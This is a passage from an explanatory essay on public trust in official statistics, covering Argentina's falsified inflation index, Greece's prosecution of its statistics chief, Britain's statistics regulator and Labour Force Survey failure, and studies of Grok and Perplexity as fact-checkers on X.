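In 2011, Moreno demanded that private consultants hand over their methods. Most refused, and the government fined some of them 500,000 pesos each. A judge rejected the fines, but in September the consultants received letters threatening criminal prosecution if they continued to publish. By then, opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, had begun publishing a monthly average of the private estimates under their own names. This kept the rival figures in public view, but the alternative to the government's number now came from the government's opponents.

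Foreign institutions took longer to stop trusting INDEC. *The Economist* replaced the official figure with the PriceStats index in February 2012, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina a year later. In January 2014, INDEC introduced a new index, which roughly matched the private ones for a few months before drifting below them again. The falsification ended only when the opposition won the presidency. In December 2015, INDEC's new director, Jorge Todesca, compared the institute to "scorched earth" and suspended the price index. Bevacqua returned as technical director, announced in January 2016 that a new index would take eight months, and lost her job again the following month.

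### What people did with a number they knew was false

Households noticed the falsification. In a monthly survey by Torcuato Di Tella University, median expected inflation soon moved away from the official rate and towards the unofficial ones. People may have ignored INDEC, or they may have still listened to it and adjusted its figures. Cavallo and colleagues ran an experiment in December 2012 to distinguish between these explanations, which the survey could not do.

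The experiment was part of an online opinion poll with 3,138 respondents. A control group received no information. Everyone else read one sentence that gave an annual inflation rate of 10%, 20% or 30% and attributed the figure to either an official INDEC indicator or an unofficial one. All respondents then estimated inflation over the previous twelve months.

The researchers wanted to use only published figures, and the official ones varied enough to make this possible. INDEC's price index showed inflation of about 10%. Its GDP deflator, a broader measure of prices across the economy, was close to 20%, because a deflator of 10% would have implied implausible economic growth of 15% a year. Wages, which local economists often used as a proxy for inflation, were rising by about 30%. The unofficial figure of 10% was also a real estimate, from a think tank close to the government.

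The researchers compared the answers with a simple model of a Bayesian learner, meaning someone who combines old beliefs with new evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. In the model, a person's new belief about inflation is a weighted average of three things:

new belief = (1 − w₁ − w₂) × old belief + w₁ × unofficial figure + w₂ × (official figure − believed bias)

The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much the person relies on each source. The believed bias is how far the person thinks the government has shifted its figure, and it is negative when they think the government understates inflation.

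Suppose that a woman thinks inflation is 28%, believes that the government takes 10 points off, and gives any new figure a weight of 0.3. She hears an official 10%. She corrects it to 20%, and her new belief is 0.7 × 28 + 0.3 × 20 = 25.6%. An unofficial 20% needs no correction and brings her to the same 25.6%. If she had taken the official 10% at face value, she would have ended up at 22.6%, and if she had ignored it, she would have stayed at 28%. (Strictly, she should rely on the official figure slightly less, because she can't be sure that the bias is exactly 10 points.)

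These were the average estimates of past inflation in each group:

| Rate in the message | Official source | Unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |
| No message (control group) | 28.3% | 28.3% |

A higher official rate led respondents to give higher estimates, so they were not ignoring INDEC. But the same rate led to a higher estimate when it came from INDEC than when it came from an unofficial source, so they were not taking its figures at face value. An official 10% had almost the same effect as an unofficial 20%, with average estimates 0.3 points apart. The gap between an official 20% and an unofficial 30% was 1.2 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. On average, respondents seem to have added roughly the 10 points that INDEC was leaving out.

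The rest of the table fits the model less well. A weighted average of 28.3% and 30% cannot be more than 30%, yet people who read that an unofficial source put inflation at 30% gave an average estimate of 34.8%. Either they marked up the unofficial figures too, or the message changed their thinking in a way the model leaves out. So the experiment is good evidence that people allowed for a gap between the two sources, but weaker evidence that they arrived at the right inflation rate.

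People also reacted more to bad news. Raising the unofficial rate from 10% to 20% increased the average estimate by 2.5 points, while raising it from 20% to 30% increased it by 5.9. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that years of falsified statistics had taught people to suspect any low figure, even one from a private source. They had no data from before 2007 to test this, but events in 2013 are consistent with it. Price controls and a recession brought unofficial inflation down by 5 points between December 2012 and July 2013, but households' expected inflation rose by 1 point. If the researchers are right, the government's falsified figures had made it harder for people to believe that inflation was falling when it really was.

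In a comment printed with Cavallo and colleagues' paper, the economist Stefan Nagel objected to how they had obtained their official figures. The message didn't say that the 30% was wage growth, and most readers would have assumed that it came from the price index. The experiment depended on this assumption, so Nagel considered it deceptive in effect. Anyone who guessed the truth also makes the results harder to interpret. Some respondents may have simply repeated the number. In the researchers' earlier work, only about half of the reaction to this kind of message was genuine learning.

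The make-up of the sample is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about cross-partisan trust. Only 24% of respondents had voted for President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner in 2011, compared with 54% of voters nationally. And 61% had a college degree, compared with 16% of the population. The main results don't separate her supporters from her opponents. If her supporters had accepted the official figures while everyone else added 10 points, the two groups would have drawn different inflation estimates from the same announcement.

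### When readers can correct for bias

Argentines could correct the official rate because they knew which way it was wrong and by roughly how much, and because the error stayed about the same size for years. They knew this largely from the rival indexes. In the model, people revise their estimate of the government's bias partly from the gap between the official and unofficial figures. Without the unofficial figure, they have only their own impressions, which can be poor. Outside a Buenos Aires supermarket in 2013, the researchers asked shoppers how much the prices of items they had just bought had risen in a year. Prices had risen by 1.9% on average for price-controlled items and 21.7% for the others, but shoppers remembered the two groups as rising about equally.

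Nagel's comment mentions a case from Ecuador in which readers had no such warning. A software bug distorted the official inflation rate for several months, and the public's expectations followed the wrong number.

People can also correct for a bias that isn't there. Cavallo and colleagues cite a US survey in which the 32% of respondents who distrusted official inflation statistics expected inflation of 6.4% on average, compared with 4.2% among everyone else. They may have had other reasons to expect higher prices, but some were probably adding a couple of points to an unbiased figure.

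A chatbot's slant would be harder to correct for than INDEC's. A company can change overnight how its model answers political questions, as Grok's owner has done, and a reader who applies last month's correction may then overcorrect. Chatbot users also lack a shared published series that they can compare with a rival's.

### A postponed index in 2026

After 2015, INDEC recovered much of its reputation. Marco Lavagna, its director from the end of 2019, was appointed by the Peronist president Alberto Fernández and stayed on when the libertarian Javier Milei took office in December 2023. Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief's departure* (2026) notes that Peronists criticized him for staying, but his presence made Milei's main achievement, the fall in inflation, more credible. INDEC's figures showed inflation falling from 211.4% in 2023 to 31.5% in 2025, and it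 was hard to accuse a Peronist appointee of inventing this.

However, the index still used weights from a 2004 survey of household spending, and its basket included fax machines and video rentals. INDEC had prepared a new version with weights from 2017 and 2018, which Argentina had promised the IMF it would introduce by December 2025. Critics accused Lavagna of having already delayed it until after that year's midterm elections.

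On February 2, 2026, eight days before the new index was due, Lavagna resigned. Within hours, Economy Minister Luis Caputo said the change would happen only "once the disinflation process is fully consolidated", according to Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina's INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*. Caputo gave no date and said Lavagna had resigned because of the disagreement over timing.

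The new basket gives public services such as electricity, gas and water a weight of 14.5%, up from 9.4%, and the government was raising those charges quickly as it cut subsidies. Suppose that utility bills rise by 5% in a month and everything else by 2%. The old weights give monthly inflation of 2.28% and the new ones 2.44%. After a year of such months, the new index would show annual inflation more than two percentage points higher. MercoPress' *Argentina's stats chief quits as Milei's government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026) reported that the government's budget assumed inflation of 10.1% in 2026, while private forecasters expected about 20%.

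Caputo claimed that the new index "makes little difference", which is close to true over a longer period. El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reports the firm Qualy's estimate that prices had risen by 344.3% since December 2023 on the new basket, 15.5 percentage points more than on the old one. Because prices had more than quadrupled on either measure, the price level was only about 3.6% higher on the new basket. But if the difference was so small, the government had little reason to postpone the index and lose a respected director over it.

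Caputo's better argument was that if inflation fell after the switch, people would attribute the drop to the new method rather than the economy. Statistical agencies face this problem whenever they change methods, and they can deal with it by publishing both versions for a year. The argument is also weaker when most analysts expect the new method to raise the figure, because people would have little reason to accuse a government of flattering itself with an index that makes inflation look worse.

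### Why the timing mattered when no number was false

INDEC published January's inflation rate on February 10 as planned, using the old basket, and nobody has shown that the figure was wrong. Markets and the public still reacted badly. *Argentina's 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say* (Debre, 2026) reported that the main share index had fallen by several percentage points the week before, and quoted a pensioner who assumed that such figures always get "adjusted according to political needs". Political consultant Sergio Berensztein was sure that Milei's officials would not repeat the 2007 fraud, but thought the public had "every right not to trust".

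These reactions were reasonable, because a government can mislead people by choosing when to change methods. If officials have two honest methods and always use whichever gives the lower figure that year, each published number is correct by its stated method, yet inflation over ten years comes out too low. An outsider who checked any single month would find nothing wrong. The British definition of probity rules out delaying a figure to suit a policy, so the postponement was a failure by that standard even though the January number was sound.

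Argentines had been able to correct for the earlier fraud because its direction was known and its size was stable. The delay took away both advantages. After February 2026, they knew that the minister could hold back a change he disliked, but not how many smaller decisions officials had made in the same way. An announced date is valuable because it commits an agency before anyone knows whether the result will be welcome. The American Statistical Association says in its *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) that the new method had been ready for over a year and that INDEC had announced the date months ahead. Caputo replaced the date with a condition that the government would judge, using the disputed index.

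January's inflation rate was 2.9%, higher than most private forecasts. Berensztein told Debre that this was fortunate, because nobody could call such a high figure manipulated, whereas "1.2% or 2%" would not have been credible. An agency in this position can prove its honesty only by publishing bad news, so INDEC could not have convinced its critics if inflation really had fallen to 1.2%.

### INDEC since February

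Pedro Lines, INDEC's technical director since 2018, succeeded Lavagna, and the new index has still not appeared. Inflation hasn't met Caputo's condition either. *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja* (Jueguen, 2026) reports that inflation rose in July to 2.1% for the month and 33.8% over twelve months. The twelve-month rate is higher than the rate for 2025 as a whole.

In September 2026 the dispute spread to other figures. INDEC reported that economic activity had fallen by 2.9% between June and July, the largest monthly drop in six years. Milei said in a television interview that "the indicators are throwing out anything" and that seasonally adjusted series "measure badly" while the economy is changing its structure, according to MercoPress' *Milei denies a recession and says indicators are “throwing out anything”* (2026). Economists answered that the adjustment only removes patterns that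 recur every year. Milei is partly right, since those patterns can shift when some industries shrink and others grow. But activity was also 1.4% lower than in July 2025, and comparing the same month in two years avoids most of that problem.

Two days later, the president's spokesman, Adrián Ravier, accepted that some methods needed updating but ruled out doing it soon. El Cordillerano's *Tras las críticas de Milei al INDEC, el Gobierno descartó cambios* (2026) quotes him saying that a change close to an election could draw criticism from various sides. He is probably right, but Argentina holds national elections every two years, so a rule against changing methods near an election would leave few good times to update them.

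The parties have now switched roles. Peronist governments falsified the price index, and in November the leader of the Peronist senators, José Mayans, asked for INDEC's internal documents. Cabinet chief Diego Santilli replied that technical reports and memos are not public and called the existing index "robust", but gave no date for a new one, according to Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026). Agustín Salvia, who runs a long-established poverty survey at the Catholic University of Argentina, does not reject INDEC's work wholesale, according to La Arena's *Indec* (2026), but he complains of outdated baskets and says the institute will have to do what the economy minister tells it.

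INDEC still publishes figures that embarrass the government, which it did not do under Paglieri. But I think Salvia is right that its weakness is the lack of legal protection strong enough to stop a minister from vetoing a finished method. That will give whichever party is out of power reason to worry.

### Greece: accurate figures and fifteen years in court

In Greece, the false figures were for the government's deficit and debt, which EU countries report to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Greece had understated its deficit for years, and in October 2009 a newly elected government admitted that it was far larger than reported. Lenders became alarmed, and in May 2010 Greece needed a rescue loan from other euro countries and the IMF, which required deep spending cuts.

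Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF official, took charge of Greece's new statistics authority, ELSTAT, that August. In November he sent Eurostat corrected figures for 2006 to 2009, which Eurostat accepted. They put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP.

At home, Georgiou's critics accused him of inflating the deficit to justify the cuts. Courts eventually dropped that charge, but others lasted longer, including one of breach of duty for not asking ELSTAT's board to approve the figures before he sent them (Xafa 2023, *A black spot in the Greek judiciary*). One court acquitted him, and another then gave him a two-year sentence. The International Statistical Institute (ISI 2025) argued that he had followed the European code of practice for statisticians, which protects their professional independence. Under that principle, a board should not vote on a measurement such as the deficit.

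Greek courts also convicted Georgiou of "simple slander", an offence that covers true statements if they damage someone's reputation. According to Amstat News (2023), the Supreme Court annulled the appeal ruling in that case in May 2023.

European support made little difference to the prosecutors. Proto Thema's *Prosecutor says Greece's former statistics boss is guilty* (2017) reported that the European Commission stood by the reliability of ELSTAT's data for 2010 to 2015 while a Greek prosecutor was asking for a conviction. The figures had opponents on the right and the left. A larger deficit for 2009 reflected badly on the conservative New Democracy party, which had governed for most of that year, and many on the left saw it as a pretext for austerity. An outside endorsement persuades only people who trust the endorser, and Eurostat's was unlikely to persuade either group because Eurostat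 belongs to the Commission, which was helping to supervise the cuts. The prosecutions can't show how many voters of each party believed ELSTAT.

In March 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial on the breach-of-duty charge. The ruling concerned the trial, not the deficit. The Greek government challenged it in June and withdrew the challenge in July. The Supreme Court then agreed to reopen the case and annulled the conviction in September 2026, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported. Xafa, in *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT's Andreas Georgiou continues*, points out that Greek courts never investigated the people responsible for the earlier, false figures.

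## Britain's statistics office and its separate regulator

Eurostat vouched for Greece's corrected deficit, but neither Greek camp had much reason to believe it. Britain has a domestic body to vouch for its figures, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which decides whether official figures meet a published standard and publicly criticizes politicians who misuse them. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) produces most of the country's main economic and population figures. Polls show that the British public trusts the ONS far more than it trusts the government, though it is unclear whether the regulator is the reason.

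### How the split works

Both offices belong to the UK Statistics Authority, which Parliament created in a 2007 law to make official figures more independent. The Authority answers to Parliament rather than to ministers. Its board oversees both the statistics office and the regulator, so they are not fully separate.

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) judges figures against a code of practice based on the principles of trustworthiness, quality and value. Roughly, these cover how the producer behaves, how sound the data and methods are, and whether the figures are useful. Figures that pass can carry the label "accredited official statistics". If they stop meeting the standard, OSR can suspend or cancel the label. The producer can still publish the figures without the label, and can ask for a new assessment once it has fixed the problem. The latest version of the code also includes,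 for the first time, standards for how public bodies use statistics.

Until July 2017, ministers could see ONS figures up to 24 hours before publication. John Pullinger, then the National Statistician (the country's chief statistician), ended this. Government departments that publish their own statistics can still show them to ministers a day early. In January 2026, President Trump posted US jobs figures on social media the day before their release. A British minister would not normally have the ONS jobs figures early enough to do the same.

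When a politician misuses a figure, anyone can complain to OSR, which checks the claim and may publish a letter about it. It can't fine anyone or force a retraction. Both main parties have received such rebukes, though the earlier ones came from the Authority itself. In December 2008, under a Labour government, the Home Office released unfinished figures that suggested its campaign against knife crime was working, despite statisticians' objections. The Authority's chair, Michael Scholar, called the release "premature, irregular and selective". According to The Independent, the Authority later rebuked the Conservative health secretary Jeremy Hunt for falsely claiming that he had not cut the NHS.

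Counting the rebukes each party receives would be a poor test of the regulator's fairness. Ministers constantly quote official figures and have departments that produce them, so the governing party will probably be rebuked more often than its opponents. Supporters of a party that has been in office for a decade could easily mistake the higher count for bias.

### What the 2023 survey found

The research organization NatCen surveyed 2,364 adults in England, Wales and Scotland between October and December 2023. Excluding "don't know" answers, NatCen's *Public Confidence in Official Statistics* found that 87% trusted the ONS, compared with 82% for the courts, 31% for the government and 25% for the media. On the same basis, 72% agreed that ONS figures are free from political interference.

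That 72% is for ONS statistics in general. Agreement was much lower when NatCen asked about figures that parties argue over:

| Statistic | Reflects changes in the UK | Free from political interference |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 85% | 76% |
| Employment | 80% | 56% |
| Crime | 74% | 53% |

If 74% of people think the crime figures reflect real changes and 47% think politicians interfere with them, at least a fifth must, oddly, believe both.

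NatCen asked people who trusted ONS statistics to choose up to three reasons from a list. The most common was that the ONS has no vested interest in the results or doesn't manipulate them (63%), ahead of its expertise (56%). People who distrusted the statistics, about 15% of those with an opinion, most often said that politicians misrepresent them (49%). But when NatCen asked this group for their single most important reason, the top answer was that the government has a vested interest in the results or manipulates them (24%), which is a doubt about the figures themselves rather than how politicians present them after publication.

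Only about 21% of the sampled households replied. Rodgers, who reviewed the research for OSR, points out that people who trust the ONS may have been more willing to take part. If trust in the ONS were 70% among the households that didn't reply, the true level would be about 74%.

NatCen reported results by age, sex, education and occupation, but not by party or Brexit vote, so the survey can't show whether the ONS has cross-partisan trust. Its overall result does limit how large the gap between two groups could be. If Leave and Remain supporters each made up half of those with an opinion, and all the distrustful people were on the Leave side, 74% of Leave supporters would still trust the ONS, and the gap would be 26 points. Among supporters of a party backed by a fifth of the public, trust could be as low as 35%.

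Some partisan gap in trust is likely. Trust in the ONS was 93% among people with a degree and 68% among those with no qualifications, and education was one of the main dividing lines in the Brexit vote. Trust in scientists also varies by party and is lowest among supporters of the right-wing Reform UK, only 32% of whom feel that scientists are on their side, according to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not 'on their side'* (2026). But nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for statisticians.

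### How the Labour Force Survey failed

Britain's unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, which asks a sample of households about their work. Its response rate was 79% in 1993 and 36% just before the pandemic, as Markson (2024), in *ONS efforts to transform Labour Force Survey hit staff wellbeing*, reported. By the first quarter of 2023 it was 16.9%, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026). (The US household survey, which also worries statisticians, was still at 69% in 2025.)

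When the pandemic stopped face-to-face interviews, the ONS enlarged the survey's sample to compensate, but a budgeting mistake later undid this. *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025* (Devereux, 2025) describes how the ONS let some teams exceed their budgets in 2022–23 because it had underspent the year before. Those teams spent too much, and the ONS made cuts everywhere, including in the household survey teams, which hadn't been allowed to overspend. Short of interviewers, the ONS dropped the extra sample, and the survey failed almost immediately.

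By then the sample for one industry had shrunk to five people, according to internal emails described in City AM's *ONS reliability questioned after survey 'collapsed' to five respondents*. In October 2023 the ONS withdrew its main labour market figures with a day's notice. Ian Diamond, then National Statistician, told MPs that he first heard of the survey's weakness at a briefing that month. This fits what staff told Devereux, which was that senior people were reluctant to listen to bad news and some dismissed those who raised warnings as lacking accountability.

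The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) removed accreditation from the Labour Force Survey figures in November, after the ONS had already pulled them. The figures had stayed accredited while about five in six households weren't responding, so the accreditation was no use as an early warning here. *OSR's statement on the Labour Force Survey derived estimates* lists 14 sets of statistics that had lost accreditation by late 2024, including Scottish and Welsh labour market figures and a series on adult smoking.

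To estimate how far respondents differed from people who didn't answer, the ONS linked survey answers to tax records of employees' pay. Suppose 70 of 100 respondents are employees, but the tax records imply there should be 73. The ONS can then count each employee as 73/70, or about 1.04 people, and everyone else as 27/30, or 0.9. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) reports that this kind of adjustment would raise the employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points, or roughly a third of a million people of working age. The unemployment rate would change much less, so the published figures had probably exaggerated the number of people neither working nor looking for work, which politicians were treating as a national crisis.

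### Repairs since 2023

The ONS brought back face-to-face interviews, paid respondents more, recruited interviewers and enlarged the sample again. The response rate recovered to 33.4% in early 2026. The ONS now gets about as many replies as it did before the pandemic, but it says this is partly because it contacts more households, and that the margin of error on the unemployment rate is still wider than it was.

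Devereux blamed most of the problems on the ONS's own choices, including its preference for new projects over the dull work of keeping core figures sound. The government followed his recommendation to split the top job, so that an experienced manager would run the ONS while the National Statistician led on statistics. In September 2026, a committee of MPs went further, describing a toxic culture at senior levels and criticizing the Authority's board and the Cabinet Office for not acting, as UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026) reports. The board's chair and the National Statistician had both stepped down during the inquiry. That month the government named André Loranger as the new National Statistician, filling a post vacant since December 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *André Loranger appointed as new United Kingdom National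 Statistician* (2026). UK Parliament's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026) records that the Authority accepted the MPs' findings in November and agreed to revisit the leadership structure.

The survey has not regained its label. In *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs*, McKeown and Woolford (2026) told OSR that the ONS would not seek it for the repaired survey and would instead put its effort into an online replacement. OSR then changed the status from "suspended" to "cancelled". Humpherson explained for the regulator, in *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, that the cancellation did not reflect any concern about quality. The reasoning is sensible, but the result would have misled anyone who relied on the label alone, because the survey had it when its data were at their worst and lost it permanently after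 the data had improved.

### Did trust follow quality down?

The Authority's figures for trust in the ONS barely changed, at 88% in 2018, 89% in 2021 and 87% in 2023. The survey's response rate fell by more than half between early 2020 and early 2023.

However, NatCen began its interviews on October 4, 2023, only days before the ONS withdrew the figures. Few respondents can have known that anything was wrong. When the results came out, Robert Chote, then the Authority's chair, said that a change the following year would not be surprising. The 2023 survey appears to be the latest for Britain, so nobody can check whether the results changed. NISRA's *Public Awareness of and Trust in Official Statistics 2025* (2026) is more recent but covers only Northern Ireland.

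Most people might not have noticed anyway. NatCen found that 72% of people who had never heard of the ONS trusted it. Since they can't have been judging its response rates, they were presumably reacting to its name or to a general feeling that statisticians are honest. Such trust could survive a long decline in quality.

People who use the figures professionally trust some more than others. The CfM-NIESR Survey's *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics* polled 18 economists in September 2026. Over half had low or very low confidence in labour market statistics, while about three-fifths had high confidence in consumer price statistics. The panel is tiny, but its doubts about the labour market statistics are warranted.

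The argument in Britain has also been about competence. Devereux traced the failures to budgets, old software and management, not to ministers changing numbers. In November 2026 the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6%, which was good news for the Labour government, but the Labour MP Chris Curtis questioned it. Claims for unemployment benefits had risen, and tax data showed 32,000 fewer employees. In *We don't know how many people are unemployed*, Curtis (2026) added that in other months ministers get blamed for rises that may not have happened. People rarely question a figure that helps their own side, and doing so is easier when the known errors don't consistently favour one party.

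### Does the regulator cause the trust?

The surveys offer limited support for the idea that Britain's statistics office, the ONS, is highly trusted because it has an independent regulator, OSR. More than half of NatCen's respondents had never heard of OSR, and only 18% knew it at least somewhat. Once NatCen described the role, 95% agreed that an independent body should speak out against misuse of statistics, but a regulator that people don't know exists can't be their reason for trusting the ONS. Similarly, an AI company probably wouldn't earn public trust in its chatbot just by appointing an outside checker.

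The timing also leaves the cause of the rise in trust unclear. The share of people who thought ONS figures were free from political interference rose from 66% in 2014 to 70% in 2016 and 73% in 2018, according to NatCen's report on the 2018 wave. Part of that rise came before OSR took its present name and form in late 2016 and ministers lost early access in 2017. The Authority had been regulating statistics since 2008, so none of these surveys shows what people thought without a regulator.

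Comparing institutions gives a better argument that the separation may have protected trust in the ONS. Between 2021 and 2023, trust fell in the government, Parliament, the civil service, the police and the Bank of England, but not in the ONS. However, trust also held steady in the courts and the high street banks, which OSR does not regulate.

The regulator may still work indirectly. Its rules could make the ONS behave better, and its letters give an opposition politician grounds to complain about how a minister used a number instead of calling the number fake. That would direct suspicion towards politicians, which roughly matches British public opinion. In 2023 only 32% thought that the government presents official figures honestly, little different from the 28% that Research Live's *British public trust ONS statistics, 'but not how they are used'* reported from an earlier wave. Years of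 rebukes have not persuaded most people that ministers are honest with numbers, though they may have helped keep the blame off the statisticians. A survey could test part of this by telling a random half of respondents about OSR and a recent rebuke before asking everyone whether they trust the ONS.

Rodgers found only 16 relevant studies of official statistics and had to rely on work about trust in scientists, journalists and governments. She concludes that good performance is necessary for trust but not enough, and that regulators should publicly hold bad behaviour to account. Her conclusions are plausible but come mostly from general models of trust. When members of the public were asked what might increase their trust, they did request auditing and verification, but people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds.

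She also warns in her review that candour can reduce trust. In a large experiment with COVID-19 figures, Kerr and colleagues found that saying in words that a number was uncertain made people trust it less. Giving a numerical range may work better, because it can protect trust in the source when the figure is later revised. Trust also depends on whether a figure matches people's own experience. In October 2022 inflation was 11% overall but 12.5% for the poorest tenth of households, so the headline figure would have looked too low to them even though it was correct. The ONS now offers a calculator that works out a household's own inflation rate.

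## Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers on X

British ministers normally can't see or change ONS figures before publication. The chatbot Grok has no comparable protection from Elon Musk, who controls both the social network X and Grok's maker, xAI (now operating as SpaceXAI). Musk's political group, America PAC, has also spent money on US elections. Yet *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people a day ask Grok to check something they saw on X. They ask in public, so researchers can collect Grok's answers and compare them with other people's verdicts.

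### How a request works

A user who doubts a post replies to it with a message such as "@grok is this true?" Grok receives the post and the question, can search X and the web, and replies publicly. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found a median wait of 59 seconds. Perplexity, an AI search company, has an X account that people can tag in the same way.

Mentions of Grok averaged 1.27 million a day in early 2026, according to data exported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, and reached 1.8 million on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Fact-checks are a minority of requests to Grok. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) classified 169,137 exchanges from the three months after X let users tag Grok in March 2025. About 37% of the users' messages asked for information, and 18% asked whether something was true. Politics was the most common topic. The replies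 usually reached small audiences. In the sample, 77% of users tagged Grok only once, but a random sample of exchanges will miss many of a person's other requests.

Grok writes a new answer to every request, so one post can collect hundreds of answers. In June 2025, during an earlier war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv spread on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined Grok's 312 replies about it. Before X displayed a correction written by other users, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at the airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute, so a user who wanted a particular answer could have kept asking until Grok gave it. Once the correction appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though a few replies still called the video real.

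### Who asks, and whose posts they question

The largest study of these requests, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), covers English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Its numbers have changed across versions. The earliest version covered almost 1.4 million requests, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception, and the February 2026 version covered 1.67 million. The latest, from September 2026, has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*, and includes 1,555,275 requests, according to Wack and Warren. The more detailed figures on party and the experiment described below are from the February version.

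When announcing the results, Rand wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, and that Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to ask Perplexity. If X had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, Republicans would make up about 61% of the partisans asking Grok, and Democrats about 54% of those asking Perplexity. Rand's description of the pattern as "different political tribes, different AI referees" therefore overstates the split, at least for Perplexity. But Grok had been taking requests on X for only about six months, and the gap could grow as people learn more about who runs each bot.

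Users of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, which were about twice as likely to attract a request. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. A bias against Republicans at xAI is an unlikely explanation, and Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and politically mixed crowds showed the same pattern in earlier research. But the bots rate only the posts that somebody questions, so counting inaccurate ratings by party is a poor test of fairness, just as counting the British regulator's rebukes is.

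### How often the bots match professional fact-checkers

For the latest version of the study, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, the 1.4-point difference is well within the margin of error.

The February version reported less favourable results. On 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The researchers considered both bots significantly worse than a human. However, Grok 4, tested through xAI's interface for developers, matched the human rate. The two versions differ partly because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less often on the larger set of posts.

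Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, close to the 59.3% rate at which they agreed with each other. Matching that rate is a modest result, since it makes Grok roughly as good as a fourth fact-checker working alone and much worse than the panel's majority. If the three fact-checkers split two to one whenever they disagreed, they must have been unanimous on about 39% of the posts. A bot that always gave the majority verdict would then have agreed with a randomly chosen fact-checker about 80% of the time.

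The low human rate also shows that many of these posts are hard to judge. A post may pair a correct number with a misleading comparison, and careful people can disagree about whether to call it true. A statistical agency avoids much of this difficulty by defining in advance what it measures.

On posts that both bots rated, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and one rated the post true while the other rated it false 13.6% of the time. Both can be wrong even when they agree, because they search much of the same web and can find the same mistake. In June 2025, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X had both confirmed it.

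Grok is particularly weak on breaking news because it has to rely on whatever people posted in the last few hours. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes one error in a clearly partisan dispute. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, criticized President Trump's deployment of National Guard troops to Los Angeles by posting photos of them sleeping on floors. The photos were real, but Grok gave users a wrong verdict on them. Mantzarlis lists later errors about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and the strikes on Iran, and notes that X's head of product has publicly corrected Grok.

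### What happened when people knew which bot was speaking

The polls in the first section showed almost no partisan gap in trust in AI in general. Renault and colleagues tested reactions to particular bots in a survey experiment with 1,592 US adults. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis that gives a desired result.

The researchers measured how far the bots' fact-checks moved participants' beliefs, and whether knowing which model had produced a fact-check changed people's reactions. On average, the fact-checks shifted beliefs towards the verdict by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reactions divided by party, but reactions to Perplexity did not, even when people knew its name. Participants' stated trust in Grok was also highly polarized.

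Comparing named and unnamed fact-checks helps to rule out content as the explanation. If Democrats had found Grok's evidence weak or its tone annoying, their reactions would have differed from Republicans' even when Grok wasn't named. So the name must have added credibility with one party, removed it with the other, or both. Republicans presumably trusted the named fact-checks more, given who uses and owns Grok.

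This is the best evidence so far that the small partisan gap in the polls could disappear once people think of a specific product. The experiment can't show whether Democrats were reacting to Musk's politics, to news about Grok's past answers or to a general impression of X.

Perplexity's result offers some hope that a bot can persuade both sides. But I suspect many participants knew little about the company, so they had less reason to see it as partisan. Grok's reputation would be harder to repair, because people would still associate its name with partisanship even if its answers became perfectly accurate.

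The experiment also showed people fact-checks they had not requested. On X, people choose which bot to tag, so a Democrat who distrusts Grok can ask Perplexity instead. That avoids some arguments about whether to trust the fact-checker, but it also means a Grok verdict is least likely to persuade the people who didn't ask for it, including the post's author.

### What Grok told people in early 2026

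Wack and Warren studied a later period, taking a 10% random sample of the public requests to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". After they removed deleted posts and questions about posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 posts remained. They used another language model, Claude, to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. When two people and Claude coded the same 100 answers, each person almost always agreed with Claude if both had chosen true or false, but they often disagreed about which answers were mixed.

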